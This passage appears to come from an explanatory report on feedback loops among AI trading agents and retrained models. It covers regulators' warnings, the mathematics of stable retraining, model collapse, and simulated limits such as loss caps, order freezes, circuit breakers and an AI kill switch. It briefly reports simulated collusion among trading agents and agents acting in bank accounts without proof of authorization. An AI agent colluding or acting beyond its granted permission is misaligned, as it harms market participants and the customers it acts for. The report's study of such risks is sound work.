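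By March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to use more advanced AI. It also asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). On 30 June, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and that they might require new regulation (Constantin, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026).

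According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), trading firms used AI systems with greater autonomy mainly for research, help with coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. Firms found it hard to predict what these systems would do and to keep them within limits when market conditions changed. The report suggests that firms may rely on AI more directly in trading if it starts to outperform older models in tests.

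That would be a weak reason to trust it if the tests replayed past prices, which can't respond to a new agent's orders. Project Logos, which the Bank is running with the Bank for International Settlements, could help fill this gap. It has agents built on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market, where central banks can observe how the agents behave together.

In November, Hall warned more strongly than a year earlier, saying that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder for others to trade (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The concern about collusion fits the simulations by Dou and colleagues, but the simulations don't show that real agents are colluding.

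On 16 November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, so a shared flaw or manipulated information might disrupt the wider market. He also said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

Barr's other concern was bank deposits. An agent that manages a customer's savings might notice a higher interest rate elsewhere, or signs that a bank is in trouble, and move the money at once. If many agents did this, they could start a run like the one in Merton's story of the Last National Bank, but without having to queue. Barr said that large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without proof that the customer had authorized them. This shows that such agents are in use, but not how many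 there are or how much money they could move.

Three days later, the Financial Policy Committee reached a similar view. According to the Bank of England's record of the meeting, the use of AI agents in systemically important functions "continued to appear limited". The committee warned that agents could still speed up movements of deposits and investments by responding alike to the same information, even if each one did what its user intended. It therefore said that authorities would need to assess safeguards for the financial system as a whole, as well as controls within each firm. It also wanted a way to trace which consumer agent had acted, for whom and with what permission. Similar records for trading agents would provide much of the missing data on how much they trade.

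## Training methods that keep the loop stable

Nobody has measured the loop gain of AI agents in a real market, so developers can't assume it is low, but they can choose training methods that keep the loop stable over a wider range of gains. Many of these methods help against only one kind of instability. Some stop widening swings, like those of the twelve navigation apps that retrained every night, but don't stop a runaway in one direction, like that of twelve agents whose forecasts pushed the outcome up.

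### Taking smaller steps

The twelve apps became unstable because each replaced its forecast with the latest delay. Suppose each app instead moves its forecast only a fraction η of the way towards that delay. If every app forecasts f, the delay is 10 − 1.2f, and the next forecast is

f′ = (1 − η)·f + η·(10 − 1.2f) = (1 − 2.2η)·f + 10η

This changes the loop gain from −1.2 to 1 − 2.2η. The forecasts settle if the gain is between −1 and 1, which means η must be between 0 and 2/2.2, or about 0.91. At η = 0.5 the gain is −0.1, and forecasts that start at zero move to 5, then 4.5, then 4.55, which is almost exactly the stable value.

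When the feedback is positive, the outcome is 10 + 1.2f and the same rule gives

f′ = (1 + 0.2η)·f + 10η

The gain is now above 1 for every positive η, so smaller steps delay the runaway without preventing it.

| Step η | Loop gain | Rounds until the forecast passes 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 56 |
| 0.01 | 1.002 | 550 |

The delay can still be useful if somebody is watching and is able to intervene.

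The right step size also depends on how many others are learning. With n apps, the limit on η is 2/(1 + 0.1n), which falls from 0.91 for twelve apps to 0.18 for a hundred. A step that was small enough may become too large as more apps join. Piliouras and Yu find chaos for the same reason, since their agents keep a fixed learning rate while their collective influence grows.

Retraining less often does not have the same effect as taking smaller steps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare "greedy" deployment, which releases the model after every small training step, with "lazy" deployment, which trains on much more data between releases. Lazy deployment needs fewer releases, but each one comes close to a full refit. If the twelve apps refitted fully once a week instead of every night, their forecasts would still swing wider each time, but the swings would grow more slowly.

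### Penalizing large forecasts

Stopping a runaway in one direction requires a method that lowers the loop gain itself. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, published in July 2026, Hardt analyzes a common method that adds a penalty of δ times the squared forecast to the squared error. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise. The penalty also shrinks each new forecast to 1/(1 + δ) of the best-fitting value, which divides the loop gain by 1 + δ. Retraining then settles whenever the original gain, ignoring its sign, is below 1 + δ.

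For the twelve agents with a gain of 1.2, any δ above 0.2 is enough to keep the loop stable. At δ = 0.5 the gain is 0.8, the forecasts settle at 33.3 and the outcome settles at 50, but every forecast is a third too low. A larger penalty makes the outcome steadier but increases the forecast error relative to the outcome. At δ = 2.4, twice the original gain, the agents forecast 4.5 and the outcome is 15.5.

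Hardt shows how a developer who knows the strength of the feedback can convert the penalized forecast into the one that would be exactly right without a penalty. In this example the conversion gives −50. That forecast is unstable under ordinary retraining, like the forecast fall of 100 cents in the earlier share example.

Hardt's other method suits models used only to rank things, such as videos or shares. After each retraining, the developer rescales all the forecasts to keep their overall size fixed. Positive feedback can then no longer inflate them, and the ranking approaches the one the stable signal alone would give. If a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, the ranking still ends up following quality, and a measure of its error shrinks by at least a tenth per round. This result assumes that the feedback is equally strong for every item.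 The method is also useless for a single price forecast, because the agent needs to know the forecast's size. Hardt's results are mathematical, and the paper contains no experiments.

### Retraining on all past data

A developer who fits each model to all the data so far also takes smaller and smaller steps, even without meaning to. When the forecast is a simple average, the tenth observation moves it only a tenth of the way toward the new value, so the step η falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The twelve apps' forecasts would run 10, 4, 4.4, 4.48 and settle at 4.55.

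Since η keeps falling, it eventually drops below the limit for any number of apps, but the forecast error can grow sharply in the early rounds. With a hundred apps, it would grow 252-fold over the first five rounds before shrinking. In the one-directional case, the forecast would pass 100 after about 160 rounds instead of seven, and would keep rising, but more and more slowly.

Forecasts can settle even when the outcomes they influence keep alternating. Farina and Perdomo apply this kind of retraining to the road that jams whenever the forecast probability of a jam is at most 1/2. Starting from 0, the forecasts run 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and approach 1/2. But every other forecast is exactly 1/2 and the rest are slightly above it, so the road still jams every other day. The forecasts are more accurate, with a squared error close to 0.25 instead of 1. A developer who looked only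 at the model would conclude that the feedback had died out, even though drivers would notice no difference.

Old data also make a model slow to respond to real change. If a new bridge permanently shortens the delay after 200 days of records, a simple average needs roughly another 200 days to move halfway to the new level. Similarly, a trading agent could still be using volatility estimates from a calm decade well into a crisis.

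One compromise is to train on only some of the old data. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that averaging the last two data sets raises the threshold for guaranteed convergence from 1 to about 1.155. They measure sensitivity differently from the basic theorem, so their ratio is not directly comparable with the loop gain. In the app example, averaging the last two days would let up to 19 apps settle instead of nine. It would not help the agents with positive feedback.

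Khorsandi and colleagues also simulated credit scoring in which applicants changed some of their recorded features in response to the model. They measured how much each model's loss changed when people reacted to its deployment. Training on two data sets instead of one nearly halved that change, especially in the early rounds, while larger windows brought diminishing improvements. Their proofs partly explain these results. Under the conditions of the basic theorem, no weighting of past data can reduce the ratio εβ/γ by more than half in some hard cases. For example, if ordinary retraining shrinks the error to 0.8 of its size each round, using old data can at best lower that factor to 0.4 in such a case.

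### No-regret learning

The methods described so far work only for some strengths or directions of feedback. In 2026, Farina and Perdomo proved a theorem that holds for any distribution map, including those with jumps, but its guarantee is weaker.

A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. In no-regret learning, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Retraining on only the latest data may not achieve this. On the alternating road, it loses 1 per round, while a fixed forecast of 1/2 would have lost 0.25, so its regret grows by 0.75 every round. Retraining on all past data is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex.

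Suppose a no-regret learner has deployed models θ₁ to θ_T, and the developer now picks one of them uniformly at random for each new prediction. By the theorem, this mixture is performatively stable to within Regret/T, meaning that no single model would have an expected loss lower by more than that amount on the data the mixture produces.

1. The mixture's expected loss is the average, over the T rounds, of what each model loses on the data it produces.
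2. A rival model has to face the same data, so its expected loss is also an average over those T rounds.
3. The learner has already seen data from every round. The world produced them after the learner had chosen that round's model, so the differences due to chance average out to zero.
4. On the data that the learner saw, the rival's advantage is at most Regret/T, by the definition of regret.

None of these steps depends on how people respond to the models. For squared error and forecasts between 0 and 1, retraining on all past data has a regret of at most 1 + ln T after T rounds. The mixture is therefore stable to within 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000.

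The theorem extends to many players with almost the same proof. If every player uses a no-regret method on its own losses, the mixture of their joint choices is stable to within the largest regret of any player divided by T. This condition does not depend on the number of players or their collective influence, whereas the condition in the theorem of Narang and colleagues gets harder to satisfy as players join. But because the mixture is over joint choices, all the developers would have to deploy their models from the same randomly drawn round. If each drew a round separately, they would produce combinations of models that had never been deployed together, and the guarantee would not cover them.

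Deployments can also be scarce. In a follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. If the loss is convex but has no guaranteed curvature, the no-regret method can take on the order of a million deployments to get within 0.001 of stability. Their new method chooses each model to rule out a large part of the remaining possibilities. It needs roughly d·log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the accepted error. With 20 parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 140 deployments, ignoring constant factors. This would still take a platform several years, and the method is impractical for a language model with billions of parameters.

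The same paper shows that a developer doesn't need to randomize if the ratio εβ/γ is at most 1, because averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture then gives a single stable model. Averaging fails on the alternating road, where the response jumps and no single forecast is stable, including the average forecast, which is close to 1/2.

### Stable at the worst point

Farina and Perdomo argue that their theorem helps explain why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. They use the term for cases where developers keep replacing their models because each one fits the new data badly. The theorem doesn't rule out runaway prices.

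Suppose the twelve agents with positive feedback can only make forecasts from 0 to 100. Their forecasts rise as before until they reach the cap, where the outcome is 10 + 1.2 × 100 = 130. Every forecast is then 30 too low, so the squared error is 900. Retraining still returns the same model every time, because 100 is the closest allowed forecast to 130. The agents have almost no regret per round, because no fixed forecast would have done better on the data collected at the cap.

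If all twelve agents had forecast 0, the outcome would have been 10 and the squared error 100. The stable forecast, 100, has the largest error of any forecast the agents could share. No agent can fix this alone, because one that forecast 0 while the others stayed at 100 would face an outcome of 120 and miss by 120. Each of the twelve developers could still give a regulator a valid proof that its own model was stable.

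### Language models trained on model-written text

Language model developers also face a retraining loop, because the web text they train on increasingly comes from earlier models. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety in generative models trained on their predecessors' output. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024).

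Rare content disappears first. Suppose a phrase makes up one in a thousand of the phrases a model writes, and the next model trains on a sample of a thousand phrases. There is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't contain the phrase. A model trained without it may never write it, and then all later models lose it too. Each generation adds new sampling errors, and when models train only on the previous model's text, nothing corrects them. The loop gain is then 1, so errors add up instead of fading.

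Whether this happens depends largely on what developers do with the old data. In early experiments, Shumailov's group trained each model only on samples from the previous one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping all the earlier data. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The next model started from scratch and trained either on the new collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original. The table gives the models' loss on original stories they had not seen, where lower is better.

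| Model | First model | Fourth model, replacing | Fourth model, accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Replacing the training data had raised the loss to 2.91 by the tenth GPT-2 model. A loss of 1.82 means a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely next words or word pieces, and a loss of 2.91 corresponds to about eighteen. When the models wrote less varied text, the tenth model's loss reached 9.85.

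Accumulating helps because it keeps the old data, not just because it gives later models more text to train on. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old stories with an equal amount of newly generated ones, the fourth GPT-2 model's loss still rose to 2.18. They also proved a version of the result for linear models. With replacing, the error after n generations is n times the first model's error. With accumulating, it never exceeds 1.65 times the first model's error, because the new noise in generation i has a weight of 1/i and the sum of the squared weights, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, stays below 1.65.

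The results for images were less encouraging. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and details such as glasses became rare in the generated faces.

Researchers disagree about how much harm model-written text does, partly because they use "collapse" for different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a stronger result, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These findings are compatible, because a model's error can stay bounded and still stop falling. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also reports that accumulating data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) finds that a single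 round of large-scale training on synthetic data does not necessarily hurt, and that the right mixture with natural text can help. However, textbook-style synthetic data did show signs of collapse, and results from one round are weak evidence of what would happen after ten.

### Fresh data as a stable signal

Hardt treats real text as the stable signal in this loop. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is real, each round multiplies the model's distance from the real distribution of text by λ. Without real text, the distance stays the same. With 90% synthetic text, it falls to a tenth of its starting value in 22 rounds. The share of real text can shrink over time, but not too fast. If it falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the model still approaches the real distribution, but a share that falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 shrinks too fast for that.

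Recovery is much slower in this model when the developer accumulates data. If 10% of each addition is real and nothing is ever discarded, the distance shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because the two results concern different errors. Old data protect a model that started from good text against new sampling noise, but they also preserve any flaws in the starting text. Hardt assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, which removes the sampling errors that cause collapse, so the paper explains recovery from a bad start better than it explains collapse.

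Both results also rely on a source of data that the models have not influenced. Developers can keep an archive of text from before chatbots, though it will slowly go out of date. Trading agents can't get recent prices that are free of this influence, because every recent price already reflects earlier agents' trades. They might do better to train on figures that their trades affect less, such as company earnings.

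*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) criticizes most of this research for following a single chain of models, when thousands of real models draw on shared pools of text and add to them. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested small populations of models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, fine-tuned each copy on its part, and pooled what the copies wrote. They then shuffled the pool, divided it among the copies again, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

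The single model did best at first because it had the most data, but its lead lasted fewer than four rounds in one model family and fewer than three in the other. Over all ten rounds, populations of four had the best average performance. Populations of sixteen began badly but improved. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in every round also helped, but less than using more models did. Larger models collapsed faster in populations of only one or two.

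In this experiment, diversity helped even though all the models learned from the same pool, perhaps because they didn't all lose the same information. But the models were tiny by current standards, and in the main setup they generated text without any randomness, which probably sped up the collapse. They also differed because they were trained on different random parts of one data set, while commercial models share much of their training text and many of their errors.

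### Getting competing developers to comply

Some of these methods benefit the developers who adopt them. When the delay on a road alternates between two values, an app that copies the latest value misses by the whole difference, while an app that moves its forecast halfway toward the latest value misses by two thirds of it. Moving halfway also reduces the swings for everyone, and not every app has to do it. If four of the twelve apps move halfway each night and the other eight copy the latest delay, the swings die out, but they persist if only three move halfway. No-regret learning likewise limits the losses of the developer who uses it.

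The penalty on large forecasts has the opposite problem. When all twelve agents with positive feedback use δ = 0.5, the outcome is 50 and they all forecast 33.3. If one developer drops the penalty, its forecast becomes exactly right while the others remain a third too low, but the outcome rises to 60. If five drop it, the outcome reaches 300. If a sixth drops it, the loop gain reaches 1 and the outcome grows without limit. Each developer can gain accuracy by dropping the penalty, so a voluntary agreement to keep it would probably not last.

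A single owner could impose the penalty on all its agents, and a model provider could build it into a forecasting model that many customers share. Imposing it on rival firms would take an outside authority. A financial regulator could require it of the trading firms it supervises, but it would have to inspect how they train their models, and firms outside its jurisdiction could trade the same shares without the penalty. The theorems assume that developers follow the stated method and do not address who would enforce it.

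Staggered retraining would be easier to check, because a regulator would only need to know release dates. A provider could also stagger its own retraining by giving each new version to a random half of its agents. The agents' average forecast would move about halfway to the new fit, with the same effect on the loop as η = 0.5. Like the earlier rotation of the twelve apps, this would reduce swings but not stop a runaway. Nobody seems to have tested staggered retraining on AI agents from competing developers.

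## Deployment limits that stop a cascade

Developers can change how they train AI agents to keep the loop stable, and firms, exchanges and regulators can also limit what the agents do once they are trading. These limits work even on agents that never retrain, and a broker or exchange can enforce many of them without inspecting the model. The table groups the main limits by what they change.

| What the limit changes | Examples |
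|---|---|
| How many agents act at once | A cap on AI agents' combined trades; separate markets for AI agents and people |
| How alike they act | Different risk settings for different clients; more model providers |
| How fast they act | Spreading each sale over several days |
| When they must stop | Loss limits, order freezes, market-wide halts |

Most of these limits lower one factor in the loop gain of forced selling, κ = s·b·I. If agents have different risk settings, a smaller share s of the market sells after any one price fall. A cap or a halt lowers b, the amount each agent sells for every 1% fall. Slower selling lowers the price impact I, because new buyers have time to arrive.

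### Kohli's tests of six remedies

Kohli tested six remedies in the simulation of AI wealth advisers, with the advisers managing 5% of the market. Each test compared pairs of five-year runs that had the same outside returns, clients and views, so any difference came from the remedy. The tail loss is again the five-day market fall caused by the advisers' trades, measured at the level that only 1% of periods exceed. Client welfare is the risk-free return that clients would value as much as their actual portfolios.

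| Remedy | Change in tail loss | Change in client welfare, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% | +0.03 |
| More personal views | +6% | +0.41 |
| Strong random noise in every view | +12% | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Varied risk-overlay settings | −52% | −0.02 |
| Cap on combined trades in stress | −35% | 0.00 |
| Spread trades, varied settings and cap together | −63% | +0.36 |

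Kohli varied the overlays by giving advisers different volatility targets and drawdown thresholds, and risk models with longer or shorter memories. Suppose 100 advisers all start selling when estimated volatility passes 20%. A rise from 19% to 21% then makes all 100 start selling. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 15% and 25%, only 20 start selling in response to the same rise.

The cap limited the advisers' combined trades to 10% of a normal day's volume once they passed 20%. On its own, the cap was active on about 15% of days. A stricter version cut the tail loss by 59% but was active on 54% of days, so it mostly restricted ordinary trading. When Kohli added the other two remedies, the original cap was active on only 0.7% of days, because the advisers' combined trades rarely passed the 20% threshold.

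The effects of the three remedies partly overlap. Together they cut the tail loss by less than the 76% that would have resulted if each had achieved the same percentage reduction in combination as it did alone. Varied settings alone cut it by 52%, so a platform that could adopt only one remedy would get most of the combined benefit by varying settings.

Noise made things worse because it gave the advisers more reasons to trade without changing the overlays. With the strongest noise, clients' portfolios turned over more than 11 times a year instead of about once, and the trading costs lowered their returns.

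The combination still cut the tail loss by 59% to 70% when Kohli tested 14 alternative assumptions in the simulation, including linear price impact and overlays on every adviser. In the replay of the 2020 crash with advisers managing 10% of the market, it reduced the extra fall from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, though with a margin of error of 2.6 points.

The finding that clients lose nothing is less secure. Under the same alternative assumptions, the estimated change in welfare ranged from a loss of 1.03 points a year to a gain of 2.73. None of the estimates was distinguishable from zero, so the tests could have missed a modest loss. Kohli also applied each remedy to every adviser at once, so the tests don't cover a provider that slows its sales while its competitors sell immediately. That provider might get worse prices for its clients.

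### Why the simple theory chose the wrong remedies

Kohli first used a simpler model to work out which remedy should suit which overlay. Suppose an adviser's sale lowers the price by 5%. If the adviser sells everything in one day, the squared return is 25. If it sells over five days, the price falls by about 1% a day and the squared returns add up to 5. An adviser with a volatility target reacts to squared returns, so slower selling should weaken its reaction. But the total loss is 5% either way, so slower selling shouldn't help with a drawdown rule, which sells after losses. Based on this model, the remedies were slower trades for volatility targets and varied thresholds for drawdown rules.

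The full simulation produced the opposite result. Kohli ran it with one kind of overlay at a time, applied to every adviser, at a 10% market share. The table shows the change in tail loss with its margin of error.

| Overlay on every adviser | Trades spread over five days | Varied settings |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility target | −19% ± 14 | −65% ± 20 |
| Halve holdings after a 15% loss | −34% ± 17 | −8% ± 12 |

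The simple theory included only the volatility and losses that the advisers caused. In the full simulation, most of the volatility that triggered sales came from outside, and all the advisers measured it with the same risk model. Selling more slowly can't reduce outside volatility, but giving the advisers different targets keeps them from all responding to it at once.

The theory was wrong about the drawdown rule because it assumed that a sale lowers the price permanently. In the simulation, the price partly recovers as new buyers arrive, so spreading out a large sale reduces the loss it causes and fewer other clients reach the 15% threshold. Varying that threshold added little because clients hold different proportions of shares and so already reached it at different times. In a 20% market fall, a client with 90% of their money in shares loses about 18%, while a client with 30% in shares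 loses only 6%. The ranking of the two remedies is less certain for drawdown rules than for volatility targets because the margins of error overlap.

### What more providers protect against

Switching to ten equal providers barely changed the tail loss because advisers running on different models still followed the same risk overlays. The earlier tests with false signals showed that having more providers limits the damage from a fault at any one of them, but not from a false signal that reaches them all. When a false signal did reach them all, combining spread trades, varied settings and a cap still reduced the fall from 1.22% to 0.64%.

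Kohli also recommends model diversity to prevent crowding, where many clients buy or sell the same few shares at once. The simulation offers only weak support for this. Spreading clients over more providers reduced these movements between shares by about 1%, within the margin of error, and by 5% (± 3) when advisers acted strongly on their views. More personal views reduced them by 10% and 15% in the same two cases, but also raised the tail loss for the whole market, by 17% in the second case. A rule meant to prevent crowding could therefore make a market-wide sell-off slightly worse.

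### Limits that don't wait for the model

Kohli's day-by-day simulation can't test limits that have to work within minutes. Wang and Saxena simulated one hour of trading in a single stock, second by second. The stock's underlying value stays at $100, and some traders buy whenever the price is lower. Each AI agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes. Its chances of buying, selling or holding come from a language model's answers to repeated questions about similar market conditions. Agents based on DeepSeek often sell all their shares after a large price drop if they have already lost money.

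Wang and Saxena started a crash like the one in 2010 by having an outside seller dump 220,000 shares in five minutes. Without AI agents, the price fell by 9.2% before recovering. Adding 200 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 13.8%, and doubling their number took it to 17.3%. When there were 800 of them, the price fell by 23.7%. They also tried a smaller shock of 120,000 shares sold over ten minutes. They tested the following limits with 400 agents.

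| Market | Deepest fall, smaller shock | Deepest fall, 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no limits | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, exchange's own pause | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, loss limit | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, order freeze | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The order freeze blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes after the price falls unusually sharply within one minute. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of its position and caps its holding at 300 shares. Both use prices from the broker and take effect without waiting for a language model to respond.

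The exchange's pause is modeled on Limit Up-Limit Down, a rule for large American shares. The rule keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. In the larger crash, it paused trading twice per run on average but removed only about half of the extra fall. In the smaller shock, it made no difference. The five-minute average falls along with the price, so the price can fall a long way over several minutes without reaching the limit. The agents' orders also waited during a pause and went through afterwards.

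The loss limit worked because it made agents stop trading rather than sell. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, a common order that sells a position once its loss reaches a set level, which was again 3%. The first sales pushed other agents past their own 3% limit, and those agents' sales pushed still more past theirs. The stop-loss orders bypassed the order freeze, so even with the freeze on, the price fell by more than half in all 150 runs of the 2010-sized crash.

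When a loss limit stops an agent from trading, its client still holds the falling share and may lose more. Wang and Saxena therefore tested a case where the share really did lose 8% of its value. Without limits, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their clients ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. But none of these clients had borrowed money. A fund that owes its lender more margin can't choose to stop selling, and a loss limit doesn't prevent the sale if the lender seizes the shares and sells them.

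The crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9% when the agents made a decision every minute instead of every four minutes. Splitting each sale into four orders reduced it to 11.2%, which agrees with Kohli's result for spread trades. Mixing three language models reduced it to 12.8%, mainly because one of the three never sold just because the price had fallen. Mixing models helps when they respond differently to a falling price, and the number of companies that supply them is a poor indicator of whether they do.

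The order freeze sometimes stopped agents when nothing was wrong, because their own trades could set it off. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 agents based on a Gemini model 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5 and still kept the agents from making any of the shocks much worse.

Two features of the simulation favor the freeze. The traders who always buy when the share is cheap are not AI agents, so they can keep buying during the freeze, although any agents that would have bought cannot. The agents also don't know that a freeze exists, so they never sell early to avoid it.

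### Market-wide circuit breakers

Traders in real markets know what will trigger a halt, because exchanges publish the rules. A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares after a large fall in an index. American exchanges adopted theirs in 1988 in response to the October 1987 crash. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day.

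The US stock market's circuit breaker had halted trading only once, in 1997, before it did so four times in March 2020 as Covid-19 spread.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed lower than it had been when the halt began. A pause can't remove bad news and isn't meant to, so the lower closes don't show that the halts failed. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. The group consisted of exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator, advised by large trading and investment firms, so it was largely judging rules that its members had written.

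*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reached a similar conclusion from detailed trading records, finding that the halts were stabilizing on balance. It found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose just after trading resumed, but that investors also bought more of the worst-hit shares.

A circuit breaker set at 7% would do little to reduce the losses in Kohli's simulation. The simulated market already had one, and the advisers' tail loss was still 1.41% when they managed 5% of the market. Kohli considers circuit breakers necessary but says they act late.

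### The rush to sell before a halt

The main objection to circuit breakers is that investors may sell early because they fear being unable to sell later. Researchers call this the magnet effect, since it pulls the price towards the level that triggers the halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares the same theoretical market with and without a breaker. During a halt, investors can't reduce their holdings however bad the news gets, so they want to own less when it begins. The breaker therefore adds its own feedback loop, because selling lowers the price and makes a halt more likely, which leads more investors to sell.

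Chen and colleagues then examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a halt, volatility and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely, as their model predicts. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because large falls tend to bring high volatility and heavy trading even in markets without a circuit breaker.

The best-known failure was in China, which introduced a breaker with a 5% trigger in January 2016. The breaker halted trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities abolished it. According to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, the halts did not steady the market and made prices slower to adjust to news. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a few shares that reached their own daily price ceilings during the collapse. On one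 measure, the pull of those ceilings grew sixfold as the index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger. This is only indirect evidence about panic selling, because a ceiling limits price rises.

Research by the WFE, the exchanges' industry body, suggests otherwise. In March 2020, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which doesn't fit a rush to sell. But exchanges have an interest in this conclusion, and the evidence covers very little time. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left traders almost no time to rush to sell. The one on 16 March came after one second, before most of the S&P 500's shares had opened.

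The American and Chinese results may both be right, because the strength of the effect probably depends on the trigger. Hui Chen, who co-wrote the theoretical study, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that a trigger should be wider where prices normally move more. China's trigger was tighter than America's although its market was more volatile, so investors were often close to a halt. Chen also thinks exchanges should look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that a halt triggered by volatility causes a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a price level.

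None of these studies covers a market where AI agents do much of the trading. An agent that reacts only to past prices would ignore an approaching halt, as the agents in Wang and Saxena's market do. An agent that plans could learn exactly where the trigger is and sell just before it. Planning agents could therefore exploit the limit that works best on reactive ones.

### A halt for AI agents

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England asked in *Agents of change* whether markets need a new kind of circuit breaker, or a "kill switch", to restrict or halt all trading when malfunctioning AI models cause a crash (Breeden, 2026). She presented this as a question for research, and Constantin notes that she proposed no specific rules. The Bank is studying what makes agents herd, using simulations it is developing with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank. Breeden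 said this work could also examine whether agents' objectives could include public goals, such as avoiding instability.

A halt for AI agents alone would have an advantage over a general circuit breaker, because people could keep trading. South Korea already has a similar rule for trading programs, called a sidecar. If futures on the KOSPI 200 share index fall by 5% and stay there for a minute, exchanges suspend sell orders from program trading for five minutes, while individual investors can keep trading. The Korea Times (2026) reported that the sidecar was triggered on two consecutive days in late July, and that both times losses kept growing until the market-wide circuit breaker stopped all trading.

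The Korean case suggests that such a halt has limited effect, though prices might have fallen faster without it. Much of the selling may also have come from outside the programs that the sidecar covers. Fortune (2026) reported that private investors had put about 78 trillion won ($54 billion) into Korean shares in May and June. Financial News (2026) counted 13 market-wide halts in Korea since 2000, seven of them in 2026 by mid-July. Five of those seven came after new leveraged funds tied to Samsung Electronics and SK hynix were listed in late May. These funds have to sell after prices fall, and a five-minute pause doesn't remove that obligation.

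Markus Brunnermeier, an economist who helped develop the theory of liquidity spirals, thinks a kill switch could make a crisis worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's annual Jackson Hole conference in August 2026, he points out that automated market makers supply most of the liquidity in modern markets. Switching them off would remove buyers as well as sellers. It would also interrupt the trades firms use to hedge their risks, and could set off margin calls.

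Suppose that after bad news, people want to sell 100 shares in a company and buy 30, while AI agents want to sell 50 and buy 120. There are then buyers for all 150 shares on sale. If the regulator switches off the agents, people still want to sell 100 shares, but there are buyers for only 30. Wang and Saxena's order freeze also blocked some buying, because the Gemini agents sometimes bought after the price fell, but it didn't apply to the traders who always buy when the share is cheap.

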